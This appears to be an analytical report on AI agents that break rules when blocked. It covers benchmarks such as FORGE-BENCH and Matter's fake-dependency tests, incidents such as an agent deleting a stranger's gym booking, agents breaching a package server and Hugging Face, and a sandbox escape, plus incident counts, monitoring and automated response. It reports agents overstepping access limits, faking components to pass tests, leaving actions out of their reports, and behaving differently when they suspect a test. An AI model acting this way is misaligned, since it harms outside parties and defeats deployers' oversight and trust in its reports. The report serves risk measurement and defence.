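|---|---|---|
| In view | No | 0 of 300 |
| In view | Yes | 28 of 300 (9.3 per cent) |
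| Lost | No | 0 of 300 |
| Lost | Yes | 165 of 300 (55 per cent) |

The design guarantees the zeros, because an agent without the tool could not take the forbidden action. The informative comparison is between 9.3 and 55 per cent.

Pressure raised the overall rate only from 14.5 to 17.7 per cent, but this average understates its effect because no violation was possible in half of the runs. When constraints were lost and the forbidden action was available, pressure raised the rate from 49.3 to 60.7 per cent. GPT-5.6 Luna's rate rose from 37 to 63 per cent, whereas one other model became slightly less likely to break the rules. When the constraints were in view, deadline pressure made little difference. The published totals imply 13 violations in 150 runs without it and 15 in 150 with it.

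In PropensityBench, a set of simulated scenarios published in 2025, models often chose dangerous tools when the researchers applied pressure such as scarce resources. This suggests a larger role for pressure, but the benchmark was not designed to compare pressure with lost instructions, so it does not directly contradict FORGE-BENCH.

In a second experiment on ten new kinds of work, Ying and colleagues cut violations from 62 per cent to none by restoring the limits. Pressure and opportunity were present throughout, with 250 runs with the limits and 250 without. A true violation rate of about 1 per cent could still produce none in 250 runs, and 28 agents in the main experiment had broken limits they could see. Restoring the limits therefore helps greatly but does not guarantee good behaviour.

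Summarising did no harm in itself. On the four kinds of work where agents had done worst, they committed no violations in 100 runs when the summary kept the prohibitions, but committed violations in 87 per cent of runs when it left them out.

FORGE-BENCH appears to show that agents break rules even when their tasks are feasible, but sometimes the only permitted route was to ask and wait. In one task, the deployer told the agent to prepare a plan for undoing a failed software release, not to carry it out, and to wait for the release owner if a check failed. After the check failed, the faulty summary gave the objective as recovering the service and added that a direct way to undo the release was available, which the agent then used. The summary had dropped a prohibition, but it had also turned a feasible task into one that the agent could not finish without approval.

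The main experiment's results also hint that agents are more likely to lose control when they reach a dead end. Agents lost control most often, in 39 per cent of runs, when asked to recover a missing file and to report the task as blocked if the documented methods failed. The lowest rate for any task was 2 per cent. The tasks differ in many other ways, so this comparison is only suggestive.

### Ordinary errors

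Jha, Triedman and colleagues (2026), in *Agent Meltdowns*, studied how agents respond to ordinary computer errors. They gave agents simple jobs, such as summarising a file or fetching data from a website, and then made something fail. In 1,297 of 2,000 runs with such errors (65 per cent), the agent took at least one action that the study rated medium or high in severity, compared with one such action in 406 successful runs of the same kinds of job without errors. The agents left about half of these actions out of their final reports.

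These "meltdowns" include much behaviour that is not intrusion, such as searching unrelated folders, emailing a stranger to ask for the missing data, or claiming success after a failure. Some still had serious consequences. While Jha and colleagues were setting up the study, an agent looked on a researcher's website for a file that did not exist and ended up reading every text file in the researcher's code repositories. One file contained a safety test with questions about bioweapons. OpenAI blocked the account the agent was using, and university administrators and campus security eventually became involved.

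Jha and colleagues tested a scenario similar to the finance agent's locked rebate file. A user asked for a summary of a file that the agent's account could not read, but the account could give itself administrator rights without a password. In 72 runs with GPT-5 across four harnesses, they recorded 22 cases of an agent raising its own privileges. Because the user had asked for the file and the machine permitted the step, a deployer and a security officer might disagree about whether this was an intrusion.

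Other results for GPT-5 suggest that impossibility alone does not explain bad behaviour. Three tasks were impossible as set, with 72 runs for each. The runs produced 132 behaviours of medium or high severity when a file was missing from the computer, six when a program depended on a component that did not exist, and four when a web page lacked the requested details. One explanation is that an agent may look elsewhere for a missing file, but treat the job as finished when a page loads normally.

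Meltdowns were again linked to persistence. Errors made runs two to three times as long, and runs with meltdowns were longer than other runs with errors. More thinking effort did not make meltdowns less frequent. In a small pilot with Claude Opus 4.8, one agent stopped at a network block and recorded what it had found. A setting that keeps the agent working until it reaches its goal then made it continue, and it bypassed the block to look for a dataset that had never existed. A step limit could prevent some of this, but in a preliminary analysis it also prevented much of the agents' useful work.

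### Agents that could have finished

The UK AI Security Institute (AISI) has evidence that agents can take unsanctioned actions even when their task is feasible. In July 2026 it ran a hacking exercise 122 times on seven models, with developers' filters off and open internet access. According to AISI's *Incident Report*, agents in ten of these runs took 19 unsanctioned actions against real people and organisations. Nine of the ten runs used Mythos 5 (out of 43 with that model) and one used GPT-5.6 Sol (out of 35).

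In the most serious case, an agent tried to add malicious code to a real open-source project. It invented several people and used them to pressure the project's maintainer to accept the code. The maintainer refused, and AISI found no evidence of real-world harm from any of the runs.

In some runs, a mistake in the prompt led the agent to believe that no solution existed within the rules. AISI thinks near-impossible tasks probably push models towards rule-breaking. But it also found the behaviour in runs where the agent had everything it needed to solve the task as intended, so an infeasible task is not necessary for the intrusion. It could still be a strong influence, because AISI does not say how many of the ten runs had the faulty prompt or how the rates compare with and without it.

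The faulty prompts also show that an agent responds to what it believes about the task. A deployer's instructions could therefore provoke the same behaviour as an impossible task if they wrongly imply that there is no permitted solution. AISI had also not told its agents to leave outsiders alone, because it had not been clear that models trained to behave well needed that instruction.

### Giving the agent an honest way out

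Researchers can test the effect of an exit by setting tasks that nobody can complete honestly, so any apparent success must involve cheating. Matter (2026), in *Dependency Fabrication in Repository Deployment Agents*, asked agents to prepare software so that its tests would pass, but made a required component unavailable. An agent could honestly report this, or cheat by writing a fake component or changing the tests.

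In a purpose-built harness, with no special instructions, two models cheated in all 16 of their runs each. Matter then added different remedies:

| Remedy | Qwen3.5-Plus | GPT-5.6 Luna |
|---|---|---|
| None | 16 of 16 | 16 of 16 |
| A tool for reporting problems | 16 of 16 | 16 of 16 |
| A general policy against cheating | 16 of 16 | 16 of 16 |
| General policy and reporting tool | 16 of 16 | 5 of 16 |
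| Policy naming this kind of cheat, and reporting tool | 2 of 16 | 0 of 16 |
| Direct instruction not to fake components | 3 of 16 | 0 of 16 |
| Direct instruction and reporting tool that ends the run | 0 of 16 | 0 of 16 |

Neither model ever used the reporting tool when it was the only remedy. A direct instruction worked much better, but it left Qwen with no obvious way to finish, and the 13 Qwen runs that did not cheat continued to the 60-step limit. When an accepted report ended the run, 15 of the 16 Qwen runs ended that way. On a similar feasible task, every agent succeeded and none reported a problem, so the remedies did not make agents give up too easily.

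The remedy did not transfer easily to other software. In an existing harness called Repo2Run, the agent still cheated in all 16 runs after Matter added the remedy to the prompt. It worked there only after Matter changed the format of the agent's tools, used a prompt with less emphasis on passing the tests, and removed a reminder to pass them that appeared after every step.

Matter also summarises two other studies of this kind. In ImpossibleBench, Zhong, Raghunathan and Carlini (2025) gave models programming tasks whose tests contradicted the written requirements. Telling GPT-5 to stop and report such conflicts cut cheating from 92 to 1 per cent on simple tasks, but only from 66 to 54 per cent on larger ones. Letting it ask for human help cut the rate on the larger tasks to 9 per cent. Gomez (2026) tested eight models and found that cheating fell from 23.6 per cent to 15.0 per cent with a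 reporting channel, 9.7 per cent with a written policy and 5.3 per cent with both. Using both had no detectable effect on cost or on the number of tasks completed.

### Cheating, breaking a rule and breaking in

These studies are often cited for the same point, that blocked agents misbehave, but they measured different things.

| Source | Permitted way to do the job | What counted |
|---|---|---|
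| Ying and colleagues | Yes, though sometimes by asking and waiting | A forbidden action that took effect in a simulation |
| Jha and colleagues | Not in several of the scenarios | Unsafe or deceptive acts, from wide searches to raised privileges |
| Matter | No, only an honest report of failure | Passing the tests with a fake component |
| AISI | Yes, although some prompts implied otherwise | Unsanctioned actions against real people and systems |

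An agent that writes a fake component misleads the person who relies on the work, but it has not entered anyone's system. The agents in FORGE-BENCH had a ready-made tool for the forbidden action, so they did not have to find a flaw or steal a password. OpenAI sees cheating and intrusion as related because both can earn a reward in training. But none of these studies measured all three kinds of behaviour in the same model, so a high rate of cheating is weak evidence about how often the same model would break into a system.

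Comparing FORGE-BENCH with Matter's tests suggests that an infeasible task itself makes agents more likely to break rules. When agents had a permitted course of action and could see the prohibitions, they broke the rules in 9.3 per cent of runs in one of Ying's experiments and in none in another. In the SetupX harness, Matter repeated a rule against faking components at every step, but agents still faked them in 15 of 24 runs, compared with all 16 runs without the rule. One agent considered the rule, then called its fake component "the expected environment setup, not a test workaround". The models and tasks differed, and SetupX gave the agent the goal of getting tests to work, so infeasibility may not explain the whole difference.

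An infeasible task probably makes an intrusion considerably more likely without being the only cause. The agent keeps working after the permitted methods have failed, and it has no honest way to succeed. What it does then depends on its training, whether it can see its limits, and whether it has an acceptable way to stop.

### What a deployer can do now

The invented manufacturer could check that each monthly report is feasible before the finance agent starts. A short script would use the agent's own credential to try to open every file the report needs. If the script were denied access to the rebate file, it would notify the finance department, and the agent would not start until somebody had granted access or changed the assignment. This check would miss obstacles that appear only during the work. For example, the spreadsheet in May would have passed unless the script also followed the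 links inside it.

None of these studies tested such a check. AISI is adding checks that its hacking exercises can be solved by the intended route, and Anthropic now requires such checks of its testing partners, but neither has published results. The closest evidence is the difference Jha and colleagues found between runs with and without errors, which supports removing obstacles but gives little indication of how many a script would catch. The check would also not stop agents from exceeding their instructions on feasible tasks.

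The best-tested precaution is to accept a report of the block as a finished job. In Chen and colleagues' tests, blocked agents made far fewer off-limits requests when they could hand the problem to a person and knew that not finishing was acceptable. Matter's results also support naming the forbidden shortcut in the instruction and ending the run once the agent reports the block. For the finance agent, the wording might be: "If you cannot open a file, do not use another account or another copy. Name the file in your report and stop."

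The deployer would also have to remove any conflicting instruction, such as the urgent wording that Irregular warns agents may read as permission to attack. Experience with Repo2Run suggests that a new rule may fail if the rest of the prompt still requires success. Managers can also undo the change by judging the agent on the number of complete reports it delivers.

A harness that summarises earlier work can keep the deployer's prohibitions in view by copying them into each summary word for word, instead of letting a model decide what to keep. Ying and colleagues tested this, and it prevented every violation in 100 runs. But the runs were simulated and seem to have been short. In their published example of the failed release, the agent reached the decisive choice on its third turn, whereas the agents in the July attack worked for days.

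Where the limits appear in the history may matter in longer runs. In Anthropic's reruns of the Mythos 5 incident, a reminder of the limits lost more than half its effect within three turns, which is a reason to repeat them at every step. SetupX already did so, but most of its agents still broke the rule because they had an impossible task and no separate way to report it. Repeating the limits is therefore likely to work best alongside an accepted way to stop. Matter tested a similar combination on only two impossible tasks, both about installing software.

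## How often agents in ordinary use break in

The studies of blocked agents created the obstacles on purpose, so they don't measure the share of ordinary runs in which an agent breaks into something. A company needs that figure to estimate its own risk. The known cases come from three settings: agents working for users or companies, agents doing ordinary research tasks inside AI laboratories, and agents taking cybersecurity tests. News reports often group these cases together, but a break-in during a hacking exercise is weak evidence of how a finance agent will behave.

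### Agents working for users and companies

In the clearest case from ordinary use, an Australian man whom news reports call Andrew was trying out OpenClaw, an open-source harness that anyone can install, with Anthropic's Claude as the model. He asked it to book a popular morning fitness class. According to IBTimes UK's *AI Assistant Hacked Gym Booking System, Deleted Stranger's Reservation*, the agent booked places months further ahead than the gym's rules allowed. The website showed members the limit, but the booking software did not enforce it.

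Andrew was fourth on the waiting list for another class and asked whether he could move up. The agent found that the software did not check who was cancelling a reservation, and it removed the person at the front of the list. Engadget's *An OpenClaw agent reportedly hacked a gym's booking system* includes a message in which the agent called this a test that "actually went through". Andrew asked it to put the person back, but it could not. At his request, it then reported the flaw to the gym's software supplier.

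The agent had changed a stranger's data without authorisation, which was a mild intrusion. Nobody had given it a hacking exercise. As in the blocked tasks that researchers set, there was no permitted way to do what the user wanted, and the honest answer to his question was no.

The story comes from an Australian Broadcasting Corporation report of 10 August 2026, which relied largely on Andrew's account. The Australian Signals Directorate (ASD, 2026) issued a statement the next day, but it cites the broadcaster and mentions no investigation by ASD. ASD treats the case as specification gaming, in which an agent finds a shortcut that technically achieves an objective but conflicts with what the user meant. ASD's usual advice to keep agents to low-risk tasks would not have helped, because booking a gym class is already a low-risk task.

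The evidence for the other well-known case is thinner. According to Irregular, a coding agent was trying to stop a web server in February 2026 when an authentication prompt blocked it. The agent found another path to root privileges, which give unrestricted control of a machine, and took it without asking. In the full version of its MegaCorp report, Irregular links this account to a post in a Reddit forum about OpenAI. The user wrote in the title that Codex 5.3, a version of OpenAI's coding agent, had bypassed a password prompt. The case depends on one user's word, because Irregular cites no logs or confirmation from OpenAI. If the account is accurate, it closely matches what worries security staff, because the prompt was there to make sure a person agreed.

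Irregular also cites a model that collected authentication tokens from its surroundings, including one it had identified as another user's. Irregular links to an Anthropic document for this example, so the episode probably happened in the developer's own work with the model, not at a customer.

Two incidents at companies did much more damage. *When AI Agents Act on Our Behalf* (Wang, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) describes how a coding agent from Replit deleted a company founder's production database in July 2025, during a freeze on changes. In the same year, Amazon's Kiro agent, assigned to fix a bug, took a cloud service offline in mainland China for about thirteen hours. Kiro had inherited an engineer's elevated access and bypassed a rule that two people must approve changes to production systems.

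Neither incident seems to have been an intrusion. Replit's agent broke an explicit instruction but apparently did not bypass any access control. Kiro came closer because it evaded a required approval, but it used access it already had. These cases are better evidence that an agent's permissions determine the harm it does than that agents turn into intruders.

### Research tasks inside AI laboratories

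In June 2026 an OpenAI agent got into the Australian Medicare Statistics Reporting Portal, a public website with figures on the national health scheme. The two first-hand accounts are a briefing by Anthony Albanese, the prime minister, and a statement by OpenAI. Both appear in *'Extreme concern': OpenAI agent hacked Australian public health website, prime minister says* (2026), from the American network ABC News.

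Albanese said that OpenAI's research team was using an internal model for research on the internet and that the model was repeatedly blocked. The agent got round the blocks, opened both public and non-public files, and wrote files to an internal server. OpenAI said that its models were trying to look up answers and statistics for questions about Australia "during an internal evaluation", and that the activity involved several government websites and services. It said the models had obtained aggregate health statistics and internal file names, and that it had found no evidence of access to patient records. Albanese also believed that no personal information was involved, though the forensic investigation was still going on when he spoke.

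This case is hard to classify because the agent was not working for a customer, and the statement quoted by ABC News does not identify the model or the safeguards that were on. But a market research firm could also ask its agent to look up health statistics, so the case is better evidence about business use than the attack on Hugging Face, where the agents had hacking tasks. It also resembles the May episodes with the spreadsheet and the protein file.

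In August, OpenAI discovered the break-in while reviewing its records for misaligned activity. It told the Australian government on 10 September, a delay that Albanese called unacceptable. The public knows about the case because OpenAI searched its own logs. Few deployers do this, so a similar break-in by a company's agent could easily go unnoticed.

### Cybersecurity tests

Most of the best-documented intrusions come from tests in which the agents had been told to hack. Testers can calculate rates because they know how many runs they made. In AISI's exercise, agents took unsanctioned actions in 8 per cent of runs. The rate was 21 per cent for Mythos 5 and 3 per cent for GPT-5.6 Sol.

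Anthropic's first review of its own tests found about one such run in 23,500. AISI's rate is nearly 2,000 times higher. Much of the gap must come from the test conditions, since AISI gave its agents an open internet connection, while nearly all of Anthropic's agents presumably worked in environments that really were offline.

Published totals differ even for a single exercise. AISI's report lists 19 unsanctioned actions, while the Institute for Security and Technology's *What We Knew Would Happen Is Happening* gives 17 for the same exercise, 15 of them by Mythos 5. Counting runs instead of actions gives ten.

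### Four counts of incidents

Several groups have tried to count what agents have done across all settings. Their totals range from 59 to tens of thousands, mainly because the groups count different things.

Wang and colleagues collected 695 incidents from two public repositories, the AI Incident Database and AIAAIC, as they stood in June 2026. They counted any breakdown between a person and a deployed agent that had bad consequences for the people using or encountering it. Their opening example is Microsoft's Bing chatbot, which declared its love for a journalist in 2023. The 695 incidents may include intrusions, but the total does not measure how often intrusions happen.

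They also checked a random sample of 280 of the 2,775 records their search had passed over, and found that 23 belonged in the collection. If the rest are similar, the search missed about 230 incidents (2,775 × 23 ÷ 280).

The repositories themselves have gaps as well. Wang and colleagues found 20 incidents with "agent" in the title in one and 16 in the other, with only six in both. Ecologists estimate animal populations from overlaps like this one. If the two collections had picked up incidents independently, the total number of such incidents would be about 53:

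20 × 16 ÷ 6 ≈ 53

The two repositories together hold 30 incidents, which suggests that they have recorded a little over half of the total. The true share is probably lower, because both depend on the press and tend to record the same prominent stories. An incident that no journalist heard about is almost certainly missing from both.

*Replication of Agentic Security Events* (2026) covers 199 security incidents. Coding agents account for 67, the test environments of AI vendors for 30, and agents in enterprises for only 17. The enterprise number may be low only because companies publish less than programmers and security researchers do. In 82 incidents, the root cause was an untrusted instruction, the mechanism behind prompt injection, so at most 117 could involve an agent that went wrong without one. The incidents also include 89 demonstrated attacks, nearly all with an adversary.

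Manifold Security, which sells protection for AI systems, keeps a ledger of publicly reported incidents in which an agent took a harmful action its operator had not intended. On 30 October 2026 the ledger listed 59 incidents, covering July 2025 to September 2026, according to IT Brew's *What does good rogue agent disclosure etiquette look like?* Its definition of an incident fits the question best, though it includes laboratory sandbox escapes as well as incidents at companies.

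Manifold also found that the median time from an agent's first action to disclosure was 70 days, so the ledger must have been missing many incidents from August and September. Only 12 per cent of the disclosures, about seven incidents, gave the exact model and version, which is too few to compare models. Fewer than a quarter of the disclosures fully explained the root cause.

The largest number comes from *Scoop*, an Axios report by Mills (2026) that cites unnamed industry insiders. They told her that OpenAI, Anthropic and outside researchers were investigating tens of thousands of episodes in which models took steps that outside evaluators would consider problematic, such as bypassing guardrails, escaping sandboxes or hijacking websites. The episodes include failed attempts, and they come from both internal tests and the real world, though Mills does not say how many come from each. In some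 of the tests, the developers were trying to make the models misbehave.

| Source | Count | What it counts |
|---|---|---|
| Manifold Security, in IT Brew | 59 | Public reports of harmful actions that the operator did not intend |
| *Replication of Agentic Security Events* | 199 | Security incidents with agents, including demonstrated attacks |
| Wang and colleagues | 695 | Breakdowns between people and deployed agents, of any kind |
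| Mills | Tens of thousands | Problematic steps under review, including failed attempts and tests |

How serious tens of thousands of episodes are depends on how many test runs produced them. Mills's sources put the developers' test runs at hundreds of thousands or more. If there were 20,000 episodes in 500,000 runs, agents misbehaved in 4 per cent of them. In 50 million runs, the rate would be 0.04 per cent. Nobody has published the total number of runs, and the number of episodes that were real intrusions is also unknown.

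### What companies report in surveys

Surveys ask companies directly, so they don't depend on press reports. In the Cloud Security Alliance's *Autonomous but Not Controlled* (2026), 65 per cent of respondents reported at least one "AI agent-related incident" in the previous year. The Alliance, a non-profit that promotes security practices, ran the survey online in January 2026 and received 418 responses from IT and security professionals.

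Neither the summary of the survey nor the press release in which the Cloud Security Alliance (2026) announced the results defines an "AI agent-related incident". A respondent could reasonably have counted an outsider hijacking an agent, an agent deleting the wrong file with its own permissions, or an employee giving customer data to an unapproved agent. The reported consequences were data exposure (61 per cent), operational disruption (43 per cent) and financial losses (35 per cent). These do not clarify what respondents counted, since a misdirected email could cause any of the three.

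The Alliance adds that no respondent reported zero material business impact. This is odd, because some incidents should be caught before they do harm. Respondents may have counted only events that did harm, in which case the 65 per cent leaves out failed attempts to break in. The figure may equally include many ordinary mistakes.

Token Security, which sells tools for controlling agents' identities and access, commissioned and paid for the survey and helped write the questions. The Alliance's analysts interpreted the answers. A company in this business has little reason to insist on a narrow definition, though that does not make the result wrong.

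Another Cloud Security Alliance survey, for the security firm Zenity, gave a lower figure, with 47 per cent of respondents having experienced a security incident involving an agent in the past year. In the same survey, 53 per cent of organisations had seen agents exceed their intended permissions, so at least some did not regard this as a security incident, unless it had happened more than a year earlier. *aiAuthZ* (2026), a paper on controlling what agents may do, cites a survey with a higher figure of 88 per cent, which covers incidents "confirmed or suspected". The wording of the question probably explains much of the gap between 47 and 88 per cent.

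Suppose, though, that the 65 per cent is exactly right and every incident was an intrusion. It would still give the share of organisations with at least one incident, which depends heavily on how much they use agents. If each organisation makes N runs a year, and each run has the same chance p of an incident, then:

1 − (1 − p)^N = 0.65, so p ≈ 1.05 ÷ N

The chance per run would be about one in 950 at 1,000 runs a year and about one in 950,000 at a million. Many companies could not say how many runs their agents make a year, since 82 per cent of respondents had discovered agents in the past year that they had not known about.

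### Current rates by model

Developers and testing firms publish much more exact figures for individual models. In November 2026 Help Net Security reported Anthropic's tests in a deliberately weakened sandbox, which counted the scenarios in which a model used credentials or files from outside the sandbox. In December the security company Gray Swan launched its *Frontier Hazard Tracker*, which records how often agents cheated across 25 scenarios. Mills cites another figure, from Anthropic's documentation for Claude Opus 5.5, on tasks that the model could solve only by escaping its sandbox.

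| Model | What the testers counted | Rate |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Mythos 5 | Use of outside credentials or files | 39% |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | Use of outside credentials or files | 3.3% |
| Claude Mythos 5.2 | Use of outside credentials or files | 3.1% |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | Seeking to escape the sandbox | 1.5% |
| GPT-6.2 Astra | Cheating | 0.8% |
| Claude Fable 5.2 | Cheating | 4.1% |
| Gemini 4 Neon | Cheating | 8.0% |
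| Grok 4.7 | Cheating | 50.9% |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | Cheating | 62.8% |

Gray Swan's figures are the easiest to misread, because an agent can cheat without breaking into a system. They do not show that Gemini 3.8 Flash breaks into systems in most of its runs. The gap between 0.8 and 62.8 per cent still matters to a company choosing between models, because it affects whether the company can believe what its agents report.

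Using a credential from outside the sandbox is much closer to intrusion. The difficulty is that Anthropic had weakened the sandbox, so the opportunity was there for the model to take. In a business, the rate per run depends on two things:

intrusions per run = share of runs with an opportunity × share of opportunities taken

The sandbox test estimates only how often a model breaks in when it has the opportunity. If one business run in 1,000 offers a comparable opportunity, and the models take it as often as they did in the test, Mythos 5.2 would break in about 31 times per million runs and Mythos 5 about 390 times. If only one run in 100,000 offers an opportunity, the figures fall to about 0.3 and 4. Nobody has measured the share of business runs that offer an opportunity, and it must vary a great deal between companies, depending for example on whether they leave passwords in shared folders.

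The share of opportunities that an agent takes also varies with the test. The known rates for Mythos 5 are 21 per cent in AISI's exercise, 39 per cent in the weakened sandbox and about 60 per cent in Anthropic's tests with impossible tasks. Wang and colleagues similarly note of their incidents that the same model can fail differently on the same task when deployed in a different configuration.

These figures are most useful for comparing models on the same test. The drop from 39 per cent for Mythos 5 to 3.1 per cent for Mythos 5.2 suggests that training can reduce this behaviour, if the newer model behaves the same way when it does not suspect it is being tested.

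### Models that suspect a test

According to Help Net Security, Mythos 5.2 more often voiced suspicion that it was being tested than other recent Claude models did, and Anthropic acknowledges that this makes its behaviour in real use harder to predict. In *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (December 2026), AISI reported that a pre-release version of the model considered whether it might be in an alignment evaluation in 96 per cent of cases.

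A model might behave better when it suspects that somebody is checking. The measured rate is then an average over runs with suspicion and runs without it. If s is the share of runs with suspicion, a the rate of misconduct in those runs and b the rate in the others:

measured rate = s × a + (1 − s) × b

If a model suspected it was being tested in 96 per cent of runs and misbehaved in 3.1 per cent of all runs, its misbehaviour rate without suspicion would depend on how much suspicion changed its behaviour. If it never misbehaved while suspicious, the rate in the remaining runs would be 0.031 ÷ 0.04, or about 78 per cent. If suspicion made no difference, the rate would be 3.1 per cent. The 78 per cent is not an estimate, because the 96 and 3.1 per cent figures come from different tests, and a model can consider that it is being tested without believing it. It shows only that a low measured rate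 may guarantee little when nearly every run includes some suspicion.

Suspicion that a situation is a test can also make a model behave worse. Mythos 5 published a malicious package on the real internet after reasoning that the internet was simulated. A model that treats a test as a game may do things it would not do to a company it believed to be real. In that case, b would be lower than the measured rate and could be zero. Testers would have to know which effect is larger before they could correct the measured rate.

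Agents in a business may also confuse real work with a test, because a company's practice systems look much like its live ones. An agent that has learned to expect tests may suspect one in either.

### The missing figure

There is no public figure for the number of intrusions per deployed run. The incident counts and surveys do not include the number of runs, and the test rates come from situations that testers chose to tempt the agents.

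To measure how often agents break in, reviewers would need to take a large random sample of runs from agents in real use and check each run for unauthorised access. If they examined 30,000 runs and found no intrusions, the true rate could still be as high as about one in 10,000, at 95 per cent confidence. To rule out a rate above one in a million, they would need about three million runs without an intrusion.

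Reviewers will also miss some cases, so they would need to plant known intrusions in the sample and see how many they catch. Suppose that they find four real intrusions in a million runs and catch eight of every ten planted ones. The corrected rate is then:

4 ÷ (1,000,000 × 0.8) = 5 per million runs

No single organisation has all the records such a review requires. The developer can see its model use a password, but often only the deployer knows whether the agent had permission to use it. The deployer has the access logs and authorisations, but may not have the agent's reasoning or enough runs to find rare events. A useful study would therefore need developers and deployers to combine their records. It would also need to report results by model, harness and type of access, because an average over all agents would not describe any one organisation's agents.

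A year without an intrusion would be weak evidence that the invented manufacturer's finance agent is safe, because the agent runs only once a month. Even an agent that broke in on 22 per cent of its runs would have about a one in 20 chance of completing twelve runs without a break-in (0.78^12 ≈ 0.05). The company would learn more by recording every "access denied" message the agent receives and what the agent does next.

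## Whether automated response can stop an agent early

A log of denied requests shows a company what its agent tried to do, but preventing harm requires a response while the agent is still running. Hugging Face counted about 17,600 attacker actions in an attack that, according to Constellation Research's *Hugging Face OpenAI attack postmortem points to lack of AI agent visibility*, lasted four and a half days. That is about 163 actions an hour on average, so the attacker would have taken about 80 more while a security officer spent 30 minutes deciding what to do. MeriTalk's *NIST Outlines AI Incident-Response Road Map* reports that participants at a NIST workshop in May 2026 were also concerned that agent failures may unfold faster than people can react.

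Software can react in seconds, but only to something that a monitor has noticed, and only as somebody decided beforehand.

### From a signal to an action

An automated response starts when a server or network device records an event. A monitor checks whether the event is suspicious, a rule matches it to an action, and software carries out the action.

Repeated access denials are often the earliest signal. A finance agent that requests the rebate file twice may be retrying after a network fault, but one that requests it 30 times and then tries the neighbouring folders is probably looking for another way to get access. Searching files for passwords or keys is more worrying, although an agent assigned to clean up old scripts would do this legitimately. Few business tasks involve creating an account, and even fewer involve creating an administrator's account. A scan, in which a program contacts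 many machines or services to see which ones respond, is unusual for almost anything except an IT inventory tool. Unusual outbound traffic might be a large transfer or a connection to an address that the agent has never used.

Some of these signals come too late to prevent much. At 20:15 UTC on 26 June, OpenAI's agents got administrator rights over the package server, and they created two administrator accounts within 22 minutes. The alert that reached staff the next day was for a scan. A rule triggered by new administrator accounts could have started a response the evening before.

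Many deployers cannot see everything their agents do. If a supplier hosts the agent, the supplier holds the record of its steps and reasoning. But the deployer still has the logs of its own login system, file servers and cloud accounts. TechRadar's *NIST published the script for rogue AI agents. What about the victims?*, an opinion piece by an executive of the security company Mitiga, recommends using these logs to learn what is normal for each agent and raising an alert at any departure.

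The possible actions differ in how easily the company can undo them and in what they cost.

| Action | Can the company undo it? | Cost to the business |
|---|---|---|
| Block one call | Yes, the agent can repeat the call once somebody approves it | A short delay, and the agent may try another way |
| Pause the run | Yes, if the harness saved the agent's progress | Late work, and perhaps a half-finished change to a record |
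| Revoke a credential | Only by issuing a new one | Every program that uses the credential stops |
| Isolate a machine | Yes, by reconnecting it | Everyone who needs the machine loses it |

None of these actions can recall an email or a file that has already left the company. Wiping a machine, unlike isolating it, destroys evidence. When OpenAI took its package server offline in July, it kept a copy of the storage, which later helped it reconstruct what had happened.

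Isolating a machine is also less effective against an agent than against ordinary malicious software. According to ExecutiveGov's *NIST Identifies AI Incident Response and Security Gaps*, NIST's report on the May workshop notes that an agent can use many tools and connected services, so cutting off one machine may not stop it. The report calls for more work on revoking credentials and on containing an agent according to what it is authorised to reach. If a supplier hosts the agent, the deployer may have no machine to isolate, and revoking the credential is the strongest action it can take alone.

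### What OpenAI did with its alerts

OpenAI had working alarms during the summer of 2026, and its technical report records how staff responded to them.

On 27 June a cybersecurity monitoring tool reported the scan inside the research network. Responders traced it to an ExploitGym run and worked out that agents were using the package server as a message board and as a route to other systems. The on-call staff still advised that there was no need to stop the run. Two days later agents ran their own code on the server, the first instance that OpenAI can confirm.

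The next alarm came on 5 July, after the agents' traffic had brought the server down. This time responders found an unauthorised administrator account and other changes that showed agents had taken control of the server. They took it offline and revoked the agents' credentials. A rebuilt server was running at 01:16 on 6 July, less than six hours after responders opened a security incident. The new restrictions worked at first, and three attempts to reach outside addresses failed that afternoon. OpenAI restarted its cybersecurity tests on 7 July, and by 00:06 on 8 July agents had reached the internet again through a different flaw.

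According to OpenAI, the responders on 27 June had identified the message board, but the leaders responsible for detection and response did not yet appreciate it or what it meant. Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) concluded that the company missed several warning signs and failed to act on them. OpenAI concedes that, with hindsight, some early signals could have triggered an earlier response.

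OpenAI's chronology lists no alert between 8 July and 19 July, the period in which its agents broke into Hugging Face. At 12:03 on 19 July, the monitoring tool reported unusual activity by accounts associated with the package server. Responders began stopping the tests at 17:37. In those five and a half hours, agents read the 956 stored secrets, took full control of an underlying machine and created another administrator account. Responders removed 22 such accounts early the next day.

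Stopping everything took much longer. OpenAI reported that it had shut down all work with that family of research models by 23 July, but it found one more version still running on 29 July. It is now building tools that can halt tests across the company by type of agent or task. A company that cannot list its agents would struggle to pause them all, whatever its rules.

A preset rule could have changed the outcome at three points, with different effects.

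A rule that paused any run that scanned the network would have temporarily overridden the staff's judgement on 27 June. The pause might have led them to the new administrator accounts eight days sooner. But the same staff could then have restarted the run, and when OpenAI discovered the compromise in July, it resumed testing within two days. An earlier pause might only have made the discovery and the restart happen sooner.

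A rule requiring OpenAI to explain the agents' behaviour before restarting them would probably have mattered more. Between 5 and 7 July, OpenAI fixed the flaws it had found without learning why its agents were attacking the server or how they were working together. Under such a rule, somebody would very likely have had to read the message board. The rule could still have failed, because the agents next used a flaw that nobody at OpenAI knew about.

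On 19 July, automatic action at 12:03 could have prevented the theft of the secrets at 14:43. An instruction to pause the run responsible would have failed, because OpenAI had not yet connected the alert with ExploitGym. Revoking the credentials of the accounts in the alert might have worked, but it would not have helped Hugging Face, whose data had been taken nearly a week earlier.

### Replaying July with better monitors

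OpenAI says its present monitoring system would have caught the initial activity and paged the security team more than a day before the agents breached Hugging Face. The system checks agents' actions and available reasoning for signs such as deception, data theft or attempts to get round security controls.

If this is right, staff would have had enough time to prevent the attack on Hugging Face, but they might still have been too late to protect the first outside victim, the Modal customer. Agents broke into that customer's application at 08:30 on 9 July, about 44 hours before Hugging Face's server first returned internal files, and "more than a day" could be more or less than 44 hours.

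The claim comes from a replay, in which a developer runs a new monitor over the records of an old incident. Replays are useful because they use real behaviour instead of an imitation. But OpenAI had studied this behaviour for weeks and knew what to look for, so the test was easier than the next incident will be. OpenAI also does not say how often the monitor raises the alarm over harmless work, so outsiders cannot tell how staff would have interpreted its alert. On 27 June, staff received an alert, understood much of it and let the run continue.

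OpenAI also ran its automatic reviewer, which it offers to Codex customers, on records of past runs. The reviewer is a second model that checks each tool call needing elevated permissions before the call is made, and can block it or ask the user to confirm it. In preliminary experiments, it would have flagged most of the dangerous actions in each run tested. OpenAI does not report how many runs there were or what share of harmless actions the reviewer would have flagged.

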